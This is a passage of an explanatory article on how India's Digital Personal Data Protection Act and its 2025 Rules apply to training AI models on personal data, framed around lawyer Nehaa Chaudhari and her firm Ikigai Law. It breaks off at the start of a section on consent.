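# Nehaa Chaudhari on India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act and AI training data

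## Who is Nehaa Chaudhari, and what law is the commentary about?

Nehaa Chaudhari is a technology lawyer and a partner at Ikigai Law, an Indian firm that works mainly for technology businesses. She has commented on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the DPDP Act), India's first general law on digital personal data, and on the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY)'s Rules for implementing it. The Act matters to companies that train AI models because the text, images and records in training data are often about identifiable people. Most of its duties begin only in May 2027, so companies preparing for them have to rely on the text of the law and on what lawyers and officials have said about it.

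### Chaudhari's work and public comments

Legal 500, a directory that ranks law firms, lists Chaudhari as a leading partner in data protection and notes her long experience with cross-border cases, though another partner, Sreenidhi Srinivasan, heads the firm's data practice. Its entry on technology work describes advisory and public policy work for large technology companies, venture capital firms and start-ups. Public policy work at a law firm usually means helping clients understand and respond to rules that a government is still drafting. Chambers, another directory, places her in Band 3 for technology and telecommunications in India. Such directories rely heavily on what clients and peers tell them, so a ranking is decent evidence of standing in the market, but it doesn't show that a particular reading of the Act is right.

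Chaudhari's traceable comments on the Act are few, and most date from around January 2025, when MeitY published the draft Rules for comment. Outlook India's *Explained*, an article on the draft, quotes her objection that over-prescriptive wording keeps companies from making risk-based decisions. In an Economic Times podcast, excerpted in Ikigai Law's January newsletter (2025), she worried that the law might push all kinds of websites to verify visitors' ages without the government intending it. The newsletter also links to a recorded conversation between Chaudhari and Srinivasan about the draft's effect on businesses that sell to consumers. A year later she co-chaired the ITechLaw India conference, where, according to Ikigai Law's *TechTicker Edition 74* (2026), lawyers and policymakers from several countries discussed technology law, AI governance and digital regulation.

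Neither of the two quoted comments is about training AI models, and no signed article by Chaudhari or interview with her on that subject has been found, so her view of it is unknown. The available material on AI training comes from her firm, whose publications don't reliably show what any one partner thinks.

### Ikigai Law and the Handbook

Ikigai Law's clients include companies that must comply with the Act and MeitY, the ministry that wrote the Rules. The client list it supplied to Chambers includes Microsoft, the payments company Razorpay, the delivery company Swiggy, MeitY and two Indian state governments. Some of the firm's work concerns the Act directly. Legal 500 reports that it advised Info Edge, which runs job and property websites, on complying with the new law across its platforms, and Radisson Hotels on how long to keep data.

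The firm also organises events with companies that have a stake in AI policy. Before the IndiaAI Impact Summit of February 2026, it held a roundtable on inclusive AI in Mumbai with Meta, and a symposium on AI agents in Delhi with Microsoft and the university IIIT Bangalore, among others. For the summit, it arranged a panel on business use of AI with the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies. Ikigai Law reported in the same newsletter that over the preceding year it had worked with UNESCO and MeitY on an assessment of India's readiness for AI, which drew on consultations with more than 650 people.

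Ikigai Law's *A Roundtable On AI* (2024) gives a better idea of what people in this circle want from regulation. It describes a March 2024 meeting in Bengaluru of 20 founders, investors, company lawyers and policy advisers. MeitY had just asked companies to get government permission before releasing under-tested AI models, a demand it soon dropped for start-ups. Some participants wanted AI rules graded by risk, and said the data protection officer required by the DPDP Act was a heavy cost for small companies. However, the Act requires only "significant data fiduciaries", companies that the government designates for extra duties, to have such an officer, so many start-ups may never need one. Other participants asked for more specific regulation, including certification schemes with checklists. The account does not name Chaudhari.

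The firm has an obvious reason to favour flexible rules, because clients like these pay for compliance. But complicated rules also bring a law firm work, and because the ministry is a client too, the firm has reason to keep its criticism measured. Readers can reasonably allow for these interests when they weigh the firm's legal readings, but whether those readings are correct depends on the text of the Act.

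The firm's most substantial contribution on AI training is a guide for Indian developers, the *Handbook on Data Protection and Privacy for Developers of Artificial Intelligence* (the Handbook). It launched the Handbook on 22 January 2026 with three partners:

- GIZ, the German government's development agency, whose FAIR Forward programme on AI included the project
- NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry
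- the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), a data protection body that NASSCOM set up

According to Ikigai Law's launch announcement, the partners did legal research and consulted developers, start-ups, civil society groups and researchers over several months, and practitioners contributed case studies.

GIZ's *Handbook on Data Protection and Privacy for Developers of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a 117-page guide written mainly for early-stage start-ups. The first part covers data protection: when training data counts as personal, where developers may get data, notice and consent, the grounds for using data without consent, and individuals' rights. The second part covers fairness, transparency, accountability and security. Five case studies follow, three from health care and two from farming. According to its introduction, the Handbook is not intended as a comprehensive legal manual,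 and it has no legal force.

The Handbook's launch announcement and library catalogue entry don't name an individual author, so neither supports attributing its text to Chaudhari. The Handbook is also easy to confuse with an earlier guide of the same title, which GIZ published in July 2021. Ramdas, Mishra and colleagues (2021) wrote that guide, *Handbook on Data Protection and Privacy for Developers of Artificial Intelligence*, two years before Parliament passed the DPDP Act, and they worked for other organisations.

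### What the Act covers

The Act originated in *Puttaswamy v Union of India*, the 2017 case in which the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy. Several draft bills followed, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* dates the Act's enactment to 11 August 2023.

The Act defines personal data as any data about an individual who is identifiable from it or in relation to it. A name with a phone number qualifies, and so can a record without a name if it still identifies a particular person. The Act applies only to digital data, so it does not cover a paper file until someone scans it. "Processing" covers wholly or partly automated operations on personal data, including collecting, storing, organising, combining, using, sharing and erasing it.

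Under the Act, the "data principal" is the person the data is about. The "data fiduciary" is the person or company that decides why and how to process the data, and a "data processor" is anyone who processes it on the fiduciary's behalf. Suppose a hospital hires a start-up to train a model that detects tuberculosis from recordings of coughs. The patients are the data principals, the hospital is the data fiduciary, and the start-up is a data processor as long as it works only for the hospital's purposes. If the start-up keeps the recordings to train its own product, it is deciding the purpose itself, so it becomes a data fiduciary for that use. This change matters because the Act places most duties on the fiduciary, including responsibility for what its processors do.

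To train a model, a developer collects and cleans a large dataset, then feeds it through the model in batches, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Any names, posts, photographs or medical details in the dataset go through the same steps, and the finished model can sometimes reproduce pieces of them. Collecting, storing and using this data all count as processing, so Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, conclude that anyone developing AI with such datasets must comply with data protection law.

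A data fiduciary can process personal data only with the data principal's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" listed in section 7. Consent must meet conditions such as being specific and informed. The legitimate uses include state benefits, legal obligations, medical emergencies, some employment purposes, and cases where people volunteer their data for a specified purpose and do not object to its use.

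Training an AI model is not on that list. The Act also has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" ground in European law, under which a company may weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. A developer whose project fits none of the listed uses therefore needs consent, unless the data falls outside the Act. Section 3(c)(ii), for example, excludes some publicly available personal data.

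### When the duties begin

The Act could not operate without Rules, which took longer than the government had planned. MeitY released the draft Rules on 3 January 2025, about sixteen months after the Act. Ikigai Law attributed the delay to reported industry concerns about verifying parents' consent, and to the need for home ministry clearance. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, was then aiming for final Rules by mid-2025 and a two-year transition. MeitY issued the final version (the notified Rules) in November 2025, and the main duties begin about eighteen months after that.

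Kazia and Kittane (2026) explain in *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* that the law takes effect in three stages. The first, in November 2025, brought in the provisions on the Data Protection Board, which will handle complaints and impose penalties. The second began on 13 November 2026, when the rule on consent managers took effect, according to Verma's *DPDP Dilemma* (2026). Consent managers are companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent in one place. A company applying to become one needs a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees), and IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reports that MeitY has opened an online portal for applications.

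The wider duties and the penalties begin on 13 May 2027, the stage that matters most to AI developers. Outlook India puts the largest fines at ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees). According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), an older, narrower set of rules on sensitive personal data still applies until the new regime replaces it.

These dates appear to have held. In October, India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) covered a government order on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities. In mid-November, Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026) still gave 13 May 2027 as the start of the main duties.

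The Data Protection Board of India, which will enforce the Act, had no chairperson or members as of 14 November 2026. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, but an official told Hindustan Times that the appointments were not final (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Would-be consent managers are therefore applying to a board with no members, and AI developers have nobody at the Board to settle how the Act applies to training before the duties begin.

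### The prospect of a separate AI law

India has no law specifically on AI, although the government has changed its mind about whether it needs one. In December 2025 it still preferred to rely on existing laws, including the DPDP Act, the Information Technology Act 2000 and intellectual property law. In March 2026, Kazia and Kittane wrote that the government did not foresee a standalone AI law.

That position began to shift on 11 June 2026, when Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new law specific to AI. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, saw this as contradicting the government's earlier stance, and suggested that the new provisions might instead be part of a long-planned overhaul of the Information Technology Act. On 9 July, MeitY's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, announced that the ministry would consult interested groups and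 start drafting. As Nadkarni noted, the proposed law's scope and its relationship to existing legislation were still undecided in August, so it is too early to tell whether it would change the rules on personal data in AI training.

Courts have begun to deal with AI training under other laws. On 24 July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to the news agency ANI in its case against OpenAI. The court made a preliminary finding that an exception in copyright law covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. The ruling does not permit developers to process personal data under the DPDP Act.

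On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised to publish a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation of India's future regulatory framework for AI. Later that month, he argued that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The consultation paper was not published on time. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid international concern about AI and encryption.

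## How detailed should the duties on companies be?

In her clearest statement on the Act, Chaudhari told Outlook India in January 2025 that "overly prescriptive language hinders companies from making risk-based decisions", and that the Act's Rules should leave companies some freedom to decide what works best in their circumstances. A prescriptive rule fixes the method, for example by requiring a company to encrypt every file. A risk-based rule sets a goal, such as keeping data reasonably secure, and lets the company put most effort where a failure would do most harm. The article does not identify which of the draft Rules she had in mind, so one can only test her general claim against each duty in turn.

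She was more concrete that month in an Economic Times podcast on children's data, The Morning Brief's *How India's New Data Rules Protects its Children*. Ikigai Law's *TechTicker Issue 62* (2025) reproduces the passage. She said a tick-box confirming that the visitor is over 18 might not be enough for a site with adult content, but she doubted that a news site should have to check every reader's age and identity. She said some other countries tie age checks to the content and the level of risk, and she did not see that nuance in the Indian text. She wanted the law to draw an extra distinction here, so she wasn't simply arguing for shorter Rules.

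### Security, breaches and processors

Every data fiduciary must take reasonable security safeguards. Rule 6 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025, published for public consultation* (2025) lists seven minimum safeguards, most of which leave the method open. The draft requires only "appropriate measures" to control access to computers, and it lets companies protect the data itself by encrypting it, masking or obscuring details, or replacing them with tokens. The only fixed figure is the one year for which companies must keep access logs and related personal data so that they can investigate intrusions. Ikigai Law's newsletter called this "a bit prescriptive" and possibly infeasible for some businesses. Chaudhari has used a similar phrase, but the newsletter's commentary is unsigned.

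The final text, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), is slightly looser. It introduces encryption and backups with "such as" where the draft had "including", and it adds "wherever applicable" to the duties on access control and processor contracts. HSA Advocates' *Operationalising India's Data Protection Regime* (2025) says the first change adds flexibility, because a list of examples admits other measures of the same kind. The two official texts of rule 6 differ, although Dhir & Dhir Associates' side-by-side comparison, *From Draft To Reality* (2026), lists the rule as unchanged. Companies gain little, because the draft already let them choose among the listed techniques. The consultation drew 6,915 responses, according to the government's Press Information Bureau, but outsiders can't tell who asked for the changes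 because the ministry had promised not to attribute responses publicly.

The notified Rules became more rigid elsewhere. A new provision, rule 8(3), requires every data fiduciary to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year after processing. HSA Advocates explains that these are kept for the state to use for purposes such as national security. A developer therefore cannot delete raw recordings soon after training to prevent their theft. This is the clearest example of the problem Chaudhari described, although the provision appeared ten months after her comment.

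The breach rule is strict. A company that learns of a breach must tell each affected person without delay what happened, what the likely consequences are and how they can protect themselves. It must also alert the Data Protection Board without delay and send a fuller report within 72 hours, unless the Board allows longer. The notified version barely changes the rule, though the notice to individuals no longer has to give the breach's location.

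The duty to report breaches has no exception for harmless incidents. Ikigai Law made this point about the draft in *From Principles To Practice* (2025) and about the final text in *A Closer Look At The DPDP Rules 2025* (2025). A developer who sends one customer's phone number to the wrong contractor therefore has the same reporting duties as one who loses a million medical records. Matthan (2025), in *The Digital Data Protection rules have hits and misses*, thought that the draft mostly had the right amount of detail, but named breaches as one of two areas where the government had gone too far. HSA Advocates worries that the same rule isn't specific enough, because "without delay" sets no period and so lets companies choose when to tell the people affected.

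The breach rule is also a bad fit for some AI training. Companies must notify people of a breach through their user accounts or the contact details they registered with the company. A start-up that trains its own product on a hospital's cough recordings may have neither for the patients, because they registered with the hospital.

DSCI's *FAQs on Data Fiduciary and Significant Data Fiduciary* explains that the law makes a data fiduciary responsible for its processors. The law mostly lets the fiduciary decide how to meet that responsibility. Both versions of the Rules require "appropriate" security terms in contracts with processors but don't prescribe the wording. A developer can therefore negotiate terms with a data-labelling company or cloud provider, but must still make sure the contractor protects the data. The new one-year retention period also applies to data that contractors hold.

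### The extra duties of significant data fiduciaries

*DPDP Rules, 2025*, an analysis by the digital rights group SFLC.in, lists the factors that section 10 of the Act gives the government for choosing significant data fiduciaries: the volume and sensitivity of the data, the risk to people's rights, and possible effects on sovereignty, electoral democracy, state security and public order. The factors include no minimum company size, so a small company training on medical records could qualify in principle. Storyboard18's *MeitY seeks industry views on fast-tracking DPDP Act rollout* (2026) reports that major technology companies are more likely candidates.

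Companies that might be designated for extra duties have little information to plan with. In *CIS Comments and Feedback to Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, the Centre for Internet and Society objected that the draft rules left designation to later government notifications. After the final rules came out, Ikigai Law still found the criteria broad and the timing unclear in *The DPDP Rules Have Landed* (2025). Storyboard18 reported that MeitY proposed in January 2026 to bring the extra duties forward by six months. However, Sharma (2026) still gave the original date for the main operational rules in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*.

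A designated company must appoint a data protection officer based in India. This officer represents the company before the Board and is the main contact for questions and complaints, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of India's DPDPA* describes. The Act itself requires this, so more flexible Rules could not have removed the requirement. Under both versions of the Rules, other companies need only publish contact details for someone who can answer questions about their processing.

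The company must also carry out an impact assessment and an audit every twelve months, and the Board must receive a report of the significant findings. An impact assessment examines the risks that a company's processing creates for people and how the company manages those risks. Both versions set the frequency but leave the method almost entirely open. Ikigai Law thought companies might struggle with the yearly cycle. SFLC.in wanted more detail and pointed out that European law lists what an assessment must contain. HSA Advocates still found the procedure unclear in the notified version, though the October 2026 order covered by India Briefing has since clarified the audit obligations.

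SFLC.in also noted that earlier Indian bills would have required an assessment before a company used new technologies or began large-scale profiling. Under the present rule, a company could train and release a model months before its next assessment falls due. Tying assessments to risky projects would protect people better than tying them to a fixed date, and would be closer to the risk-based approach Chaudhari favours in general terms.

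### What the algorithmic check could mean for AI developers

In the draft, the duty most relevant to AI required a significant data fiduciary to use due diligence to verify that its algorithmic software was not likely to pose a risk to data principals' rights. It covered software for hosting, displaying, uploading, modifying, publishing, transmitting, storing, updating or sharing personal data. SFLC.in could not find this duty in any of the earlier bills. The notified version extends it to "technical measures including algorithmic software". Neither version sets a test or a standard of proof, and Ikigai Law criticised both for not explaining how companies should do the checking.

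That list of operations is narrower than the Act's definition of processing, and it does not include training. The rule covers software that stores or cleans a training dataset, because the software stores or modifies personal data. A finished chatbot that repeats someone's home address is probably displaying or sharing personal data, which the list also covers. It is less clear whether the rule covers the training step itself.

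The phrase "rights of Data Principals" is also unclear. It could mean only the rights that the Act grants, such as correction and erasure, or include the wider constitutional right to privacy. A developer would mainly check that it can find and correct or remove a person's data under the narrow reading, but would also need to test whether the model reveals private details under the wide one.

A cautious company could try to extract personal data from its model before release, fix what it finds and keep a record. The rule lets it choose that method, but the company can't know in advance whether the Board will consider it enough. Smaller developers may also be affected, since a bank or social network that has to verify its software will probably ask its AI suppliers for test results. SFLC.in called the check vital but thought India might need a separate, light-touch AI law to supplement it.

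### Start-up relief, penalties and the 2024 roundtable

The government argued in the Press Information Bureau's *Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* (2025) that its framework already matched duties to the size of the business, with a lighter burden for start-ups and higher obligations for significant data fiduciaries. However, none of the 23 notified Rules creates a general exemption for start-ups. Section 17(3) of the Act instead allows the government to exempt data fiduciaries, including start-ups, from certain duties based on the volume and nature of their data. These exemptions can cover notice, accuracy, erasure, requests for access and the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries, but not security or breach reporting. A start-up has no exemption until the government grants one by notification to it or its class.

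Security and breach reporting also carry the highest penalties. Dhir & Dhir Associates gives the ceilings as ₹250 crore for security failures, ₹200 crore for not reporting a breach and ₹50 crore for other violations, although the Act's schedule also sets a ceiling of ₹150 crore for breaking the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries. Within these limits, the Board must consider how serious the default was and what the company did to limit the damage. It can also drop a case if it accepts an undertaking from the company. Risk therefore affects the penalty even for duties that apply regardless of risk, such as reporting breaches.

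The largest fine is for breaching a duty to be "reasonable", so a company that chooses its own safeguards also bears the risk of choosing badly. This helps explain why businesses want some certainty as well as flexibility. Both came up at Ikigai Law's roundtable in March 2024, ten months before the draft Rules. Founders there complained that companies unlikely to cause harm still had extra obligations, and the complaint about the cost of data protection officers was part of this. Investors asked for "baseline certainty", because basic regulation would let them invest more freely, but they too opposed a prescriptive approach.

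Lawyers at the meeting said that ministers' later statements had not cleared up MeitY's recent, ambiguous advisory on AI models. Some highly valued start-ups were unsure whether they counted as the large platforms the advisory was meant for. These were the participants' views, not evidence of Chaudhari's.

### Can the Rules be both too prescriptive and too vague?

In the same Outlook India article, Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, made nearly the opposite complaint. He called the Rules' vagueness "an intentional form of flexibility that the government has provided itself". He argued that laws usually contain clear principles that limit what officials can do, but that the government wanted to avoid such limits here and fill in the details as it saw fit.

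Both criticisms can be right, because Chaudhari wanted more discretion for companies and Gupta wanted less for the government. Her general point applies well to breach notices and the one-year retention period, which take no account of risk. His applies to the government's powers to designate companies, exempt start-ups and decide where data may go. A significant data fiduciary must keep in India any personal data the government specifies on a committee's advice. The notified Rules added only that the committee will include MeitY officials and may include officials from elsewhere in government. An AI company that trains its models on servers abroad can't tell from this which data it would have to keep in India.

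The main dispute is over words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". Ikigai Law reported in January 2025 that some civil society groups found these terms too vague without explanation, but the terms also give companies room to choose how they comply. Flexible wording suits security duties better than detailed rules would, because a hospital's scans and a shop's mailing list need different protection and security engineers broadly agree on good practice. It is harder to defend for the algorithmic check, because developers have no comparable agreement on how to verify that a model is safe for the people in its training data.

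Official guidance listing accepted tests could give developers some certainty without requiring them all to use one method. Ikigai Law expects the Board's guidance and enforcement to shape how the Rules work in practice. In January 2025, however, Gupta doubted that the Board would have enough staff to examine breaches.

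## Can a company train AI on personal data that is already public?

Chaudhari has made no known public comment on this question. Her firm, Ikigai Law, has covered it, mostly in general terms. GIZ's contents list for the Handbook includes a chapter on data sources, and the firm's launch note lists public data and responsible scraping as topics in the data protection part. Scraping means using software to copy large numbers of web pages.

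Ikigai Law's unsigned article *AI And Privacy* (2023) gave more detailed advice. It suggested that developers consider removing personal data from material they collect from public sources, or using artificially generated data. They could also filter out websites known to contain children's information, and give people who have never used the product a way to object to the use of their data. The firm warned that such objections are hard to act on because one person's details may be scattered across several versions of a dataset. The article appeared two months before the Act, so it offers advice on good practice and does not interpret the Act's exclusion for public data.

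### Which public data the Act excludes

The exclusion, section 3(c)(ii), covers personal data that the data principal has made public or caused someone else to make public, and personal data that another person had to publish under a law in force in India. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Gazette of India, 2023) gives the example of a woman who reveals personal data on social media while blogging her views. The Act doesn't apply to excluded data, so a company using it needs no consent and has none of the Act's other duties, such as keeping the data secure.

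Few comparable laws exempt public data as fully as India's does. As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, a company in Singapore can use public data without consent but must still meet the law's other obligations, and European law has no exemption for public data. However, the Indian exclusion covers data published under a legal duty only if that duty arises under Indian law. An entry that a British authority must publish in a company register would not qualify on that basis.

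Suppose a developer scrapes 1,000 records, each about a different person. Of these, 600 were posted by the people they describe, and 150 come from a register that Indian law requires an authority to publish. Other people posted the remaining 250 without being asked or legally obliged to. The exclusion covers the first two groups, or 750 records. The Act applies to the other 250, so the developer needs consent or a legitimate use for them, even though anyone can read them online.

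The developer may be unable to tell which records are excluded. A CV on a jobs website could have come from the applicant or from a recruiter, and the page may look the same either way. If the developer can confirm the origin of only 500 of the 750 excluded records, the cautious course is to drop the other 500 records in the dataset, half of which it could lawfully have used. If it keeps everything, it risks processing 250 people's data without a legal ground.

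A post about a family holiday contains the writer's personal data and probably the relatives' too, and the writer's decision to publish doesn't by itself exclude the relatives' data from the Act. The Act's wording seems to exclude the data itself, not just a particular copy, so a phone number that its owner once published probably stays excluded when someone else reposts it. However, the developer would have to trace the original post to know that.

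It is also unclear what happens when someone deletes a post after a developer has copied it, a problem the Future of Privacy Forum raised in 2024. In *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, Darugar and Rajkotwala ask whether people have made a profile public if it is visible only because of a platform's default settings. They note that the Rules do not define "made publicly available" or deal with scraped and cached copies.

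### How lawyers read the exclusion

The law firm JSA (2024) says the Act allows "unrestricted use" of publicly available data for training AI models, including through scraping. Chambers is more tentative and suggests that training on public datasets "may not fall foul" of the Act. Taken literally, JSA's phrase would exempt all 1,000 records in the example, but the text of the Act exempts only 750.

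Darugar and Rajkotwala argue that public availability doesn't give developers a general licence to train. They accept that the Act doesn't apply to a model trained only on excluded data, however large the dataset. But developers usually combine sources, and the Act still applies to any personal data that falls outside the exclusion. The two readings are closer than their wording suggests, since the developer could use the 600 self-published records under both. They differ on whether a mixed dataset can count as public as a whole.

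The narrower reading fits the text better on that point. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva similarly warns organisations not to assume that a dataset is outside the Act because it is publicly accessible or partially anonymised. India Briefing says companies must look at how each piece of information became public. It adds that the Act doesn't expressly say that excluded data becomes covered when a company combines it with other data or uses it for AI.

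India Briefing advises developers to record their sources, their reasons for relying on the exclusion and the terms on which they bought any datasets. These records could matter in a dispute because section 3 doesn't say who must prove that data was already public, whereas the Act requires a company that relies on consent to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent. Storing and reusing data after the Act's main duties begin in May 2027 is also processing, so developers can't avoid the issue by scraping the data earlier.

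Darugar and Rajkotwala also argue on constitutional grounds that courts should interpret the exclusion narrowly, because under the *Puttaswamy* judgment people keep some privacy interest in information that others can see. They concede that judges must still apply the exclusion unless they find it unconstitutional. In the meantime, they want the Data Protection Board to define public data by whether the person made a meaningful choice to publish it.

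The Board may not be able to do this in advance. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained* notes that the Board has no power to issue guidance or regulations. Unless the government acts first, developers may have to wait for the Board to decide a case, possibly about a model that a company has already released.

Even when the exclusion applies, other laws can restrict scraping. India Briefing mentions copyright, confidentiality, a website's terms of use and the rules on unauthorised access to computers.

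### What ministers have told Parliament

Ministers have described the law as stricter than its text. In August 2024 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), told the upper house that the DPDP Act's consent and transparency duties apply to the scraping of public user data, according to an IAPP article by the lawyer Ayush Sahay. Prasada repeated the position in February 2025 in a written answer, MeitY's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025). The answer lists consent among the duties of organisations that scrape "publicly available user data" and does not mention section 3(c)(ii).

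In the example, Prasada's position is broadly right about the 250 records that other people posted but wrong about the other 750. The Act's blogging illustration directly contradicts the idea that all public user data needs consent. A minister's answer can't amend an Act, so a court would probably give it little weight against such clear wording. A cautious company might still take the answer seriously, because it shows how the ministry that writes the Rules describes the law.

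Prasada also relied on section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computer systems. Sahay objects that this section doesn't deal with scraping pages that are open to everyone. A developer that gets around a login page faces more legal risk under the section than one that copies an open blog.

The conflict between the text and the ministry's answers affects public-interest projects as well as large companies. Sahay describes a research group that wanted to build a multilingual model to answer questions about debates in the lower house and in the assembly that framed India's Constitution. The group planned to use transcripts, archived broadcasts and recorded lectures, all openly available, but was unsure whether this would be legal.

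Later official statements have not settled the matter. In December 2025, Vaishnaw told the lower house that the Act covers AI models and that anyone using a citizen's personal data would need consent, according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* (2025). He was replying to general privacy concerns, so the remark is weak evidence of how he reads the exclusion.

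The Home Ministry has been more permissive about scraping by the state. In March 2026, The Federal reported in *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy, says Home Ministry* that the ministry had told a parliamentary committee that security agencies don't violate privacy when they scrape public web pages and social media posts. This doesn't help companies much, since section 7 separately lets the state process personal data for national security without consent.

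### The industry's request for an exemption

In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body with more than 600 members, asked MeitY to change the law. Nagar (2025), in *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training*, quotes from the submission. IAMAI argued that AI companies cannot feasibly check whether all the personal data accessible online was published voluntarily, and that even data published under a legal duty may resurface elsewhere long afterwards. It said restrictions would hurt start-ups most, and that Indian developers could become less competitive because the United States and China had tried to keep data protection burdens on AI companies low.

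It asked the government to amend the Act so that companies could freely use public personal data to train models or fine-tune them (train an existing model further for a particular task). Because an amendment would take time, it also asked for an interim exemption under section 17(5). Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training* explains that this section lets the government exempt companies from provisions of the Act for a fixed period, if it issues the exemption within five years of the Act's commencement. If those five years run from the first stage in November 2025, the government has until November 2030.

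IAMAI proposed that the interim exemption cover only publicly available personal data, and only when companies process it solely for training or fine-tuning. Inc42's account leaves out the limit to publicly available data, which makes the request look much broader than it was.

The complaint about feasibility is convincing, because no developer can investigate the history of every page in a large web dataset. The proposed exemption is harder to justify, because in the example it would remove the Act's protection from the 250 people whose data others posted, although they may never have wanted it online. It would also lift duties unrelated to tracing a record's origin, such as keeping the dataset secure.

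A narrower exemption could remove the need for advance consent but keep the other duties. Sahay suggests temporary relief for start-ups and researchers that maintain reasonable security and respect purpose limits. He would also require developers who train on public data to disclose the categories of data they use. This would address most of IAMAI's practical complaint with less harm to the people whose data is used.

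Two IAMAI members, the telecoms company Reliance Jio and the broadcaster Culver Max Entertainment, disagreed with the submission, so it doesn't represent the view of the entire industry. IAMAI recorded that they had "divergent views", but press reports give no reasons, so it isn't clear whether they opposed the whole request or only part of it.

No direct government reply to IAMAI has come to light. The closest thing to one is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which a MeitY-appointed committee drafted and which came out in November 2025. The *Guidelines* cite press coverage of the submission in their endnotes. They list the scope of the exemptions for training on public personal data as an open issue, although Prasada had given Parliament a firm answer on it nine months earlier. The committee thought that some such issues might require new legislation, and it recommended a review by a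 proposed AI Governance Group.

The Rules, also notified that November, did not solve the problem. At the end of the year, *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal gray zone* (Storyboard18, 2025) reported that policy experts still considered the exclusion extremely difficult to apply, because third parties publish much of the material developers use.

### Does commercial training count as research?

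For records outside the exclusion, a developer might rely on section 17(2)(b), which exempts processing for research, archiving or statistics. The processing must meet government standards, and nobody may use the data to make a decision specific to a data principal. In 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum found it unclear whether the exemption covered private companies or only academic institutions. The notified Rules have since set out safeguards, but Darugar and Rajkotwala find nothing in them to suggest that large-scale AI training automatically qualifies.

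Darugar and Rajkotwala point out that section 17(2)(b) does not distinguish between commercial and non-commercial bodies, so a company can qualify in principle. A company that studies how people mix Hindi and English, and trains an experimental speech model to test its findings, would have a good case. They think training for a commercial product will often not qualify, because companies build such models to rank, recommend or profile people. In their view, the exemption does not apply when decisions about individuals are a foreseeable and intended result of the training, as with a hiring tool trained on scraped CVs.

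The condition on decisions also allows a looser reading. On that reading, an employer who uses the hiring tool to rank a new applicant isn't deciding anything about the people whose CVs the developer used for training. However, the condition covers decisions specific to "a" data principal, which could include the new applicant. A general chatbot is an even harder case because its developer may not know whether customers will use it to write poems or screen tenants. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list the scope of the research exemption for AI as another open issue.

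### Training outside India

The Act applies to processing in India and, under section 3(b), to processing abroad connected with offering goods or services to people in India. A company that trains a chatbot in California on Indians' personal data and sells subscriptions in Delhi is probably covered, because the training produces the service it sells. If the company never offers the chatbot in India, the Act does not apply to the training, as JSA notes, even if the training involved profiling people in India.

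European law also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the European Union. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that India's 2019 data protection bill would have covered the profiling of people in India, but the government withdrew that bill in 2022 and the present Act has no such provision. Foreign developers that stay out of the Indian market can therefore scrape even the 250 records in the example without obligations under the Act.

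The law is less clear when a company trains a model for other markets and launches it in India a year later. The company could argue that the training had no connection with India at the time, while the Board could reply that the Indian service depends on that training. A similar problem arises when a foreign developer publishes a model for anyone to download and an Indian start-up builds a service on it.

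These limits partly support IAMAI's argument about competition. An Indian company that trains AI in India for export must comply with the Act, while a foreign rival that serves only the same export markets does not have to. Within India, both companies have the same legal duties, so any advantage for the foreign company would come mainly from weak enforcement. Chambers warns that the Act is difficult to enforce against companies with no tangible presence in India.

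## What do consent and purpose limits mean for training on users' data?

Chaudhari's known comments on consent concern an earlier bill, not the Act, and don't mention AI training. At a January 2022 event on the Data Protection Bill 2021, held by the news site MediaNama (2022), she said consent was pretty much the only ground on which companies could process personal data, and that this was one of their major compliance burdens. The bill also allowed processing for some "reasonable purposes", but she thought it was not ideal that a future regulator would decide what those were. She suggested adding grounds such as legitimate interests, which exists in European law and which she said could cover fraud detection, network security or direct marketing. Google, Meta and two other large companies supported the event, and businesses like theirs would gain from the change.

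Parliament left that ground out of the DPDP Act. *India's Data Law Is Stricter Than GDPR* (2026), a guest article in ICTworks, argues that this makes the consent burden heavier than under European law. The Future of Privacy Forum expects consent to be AI developers' main ground for processing personal data. Chaudhari's opinion of the final consent rules is unknown.

### Asking users for consent

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot with 10,000 adult users and already uses their chats to answer their questions. In the summer of 2027, after the Act's main duties have begun, the company decides to fine-tune its model on those chats as well.

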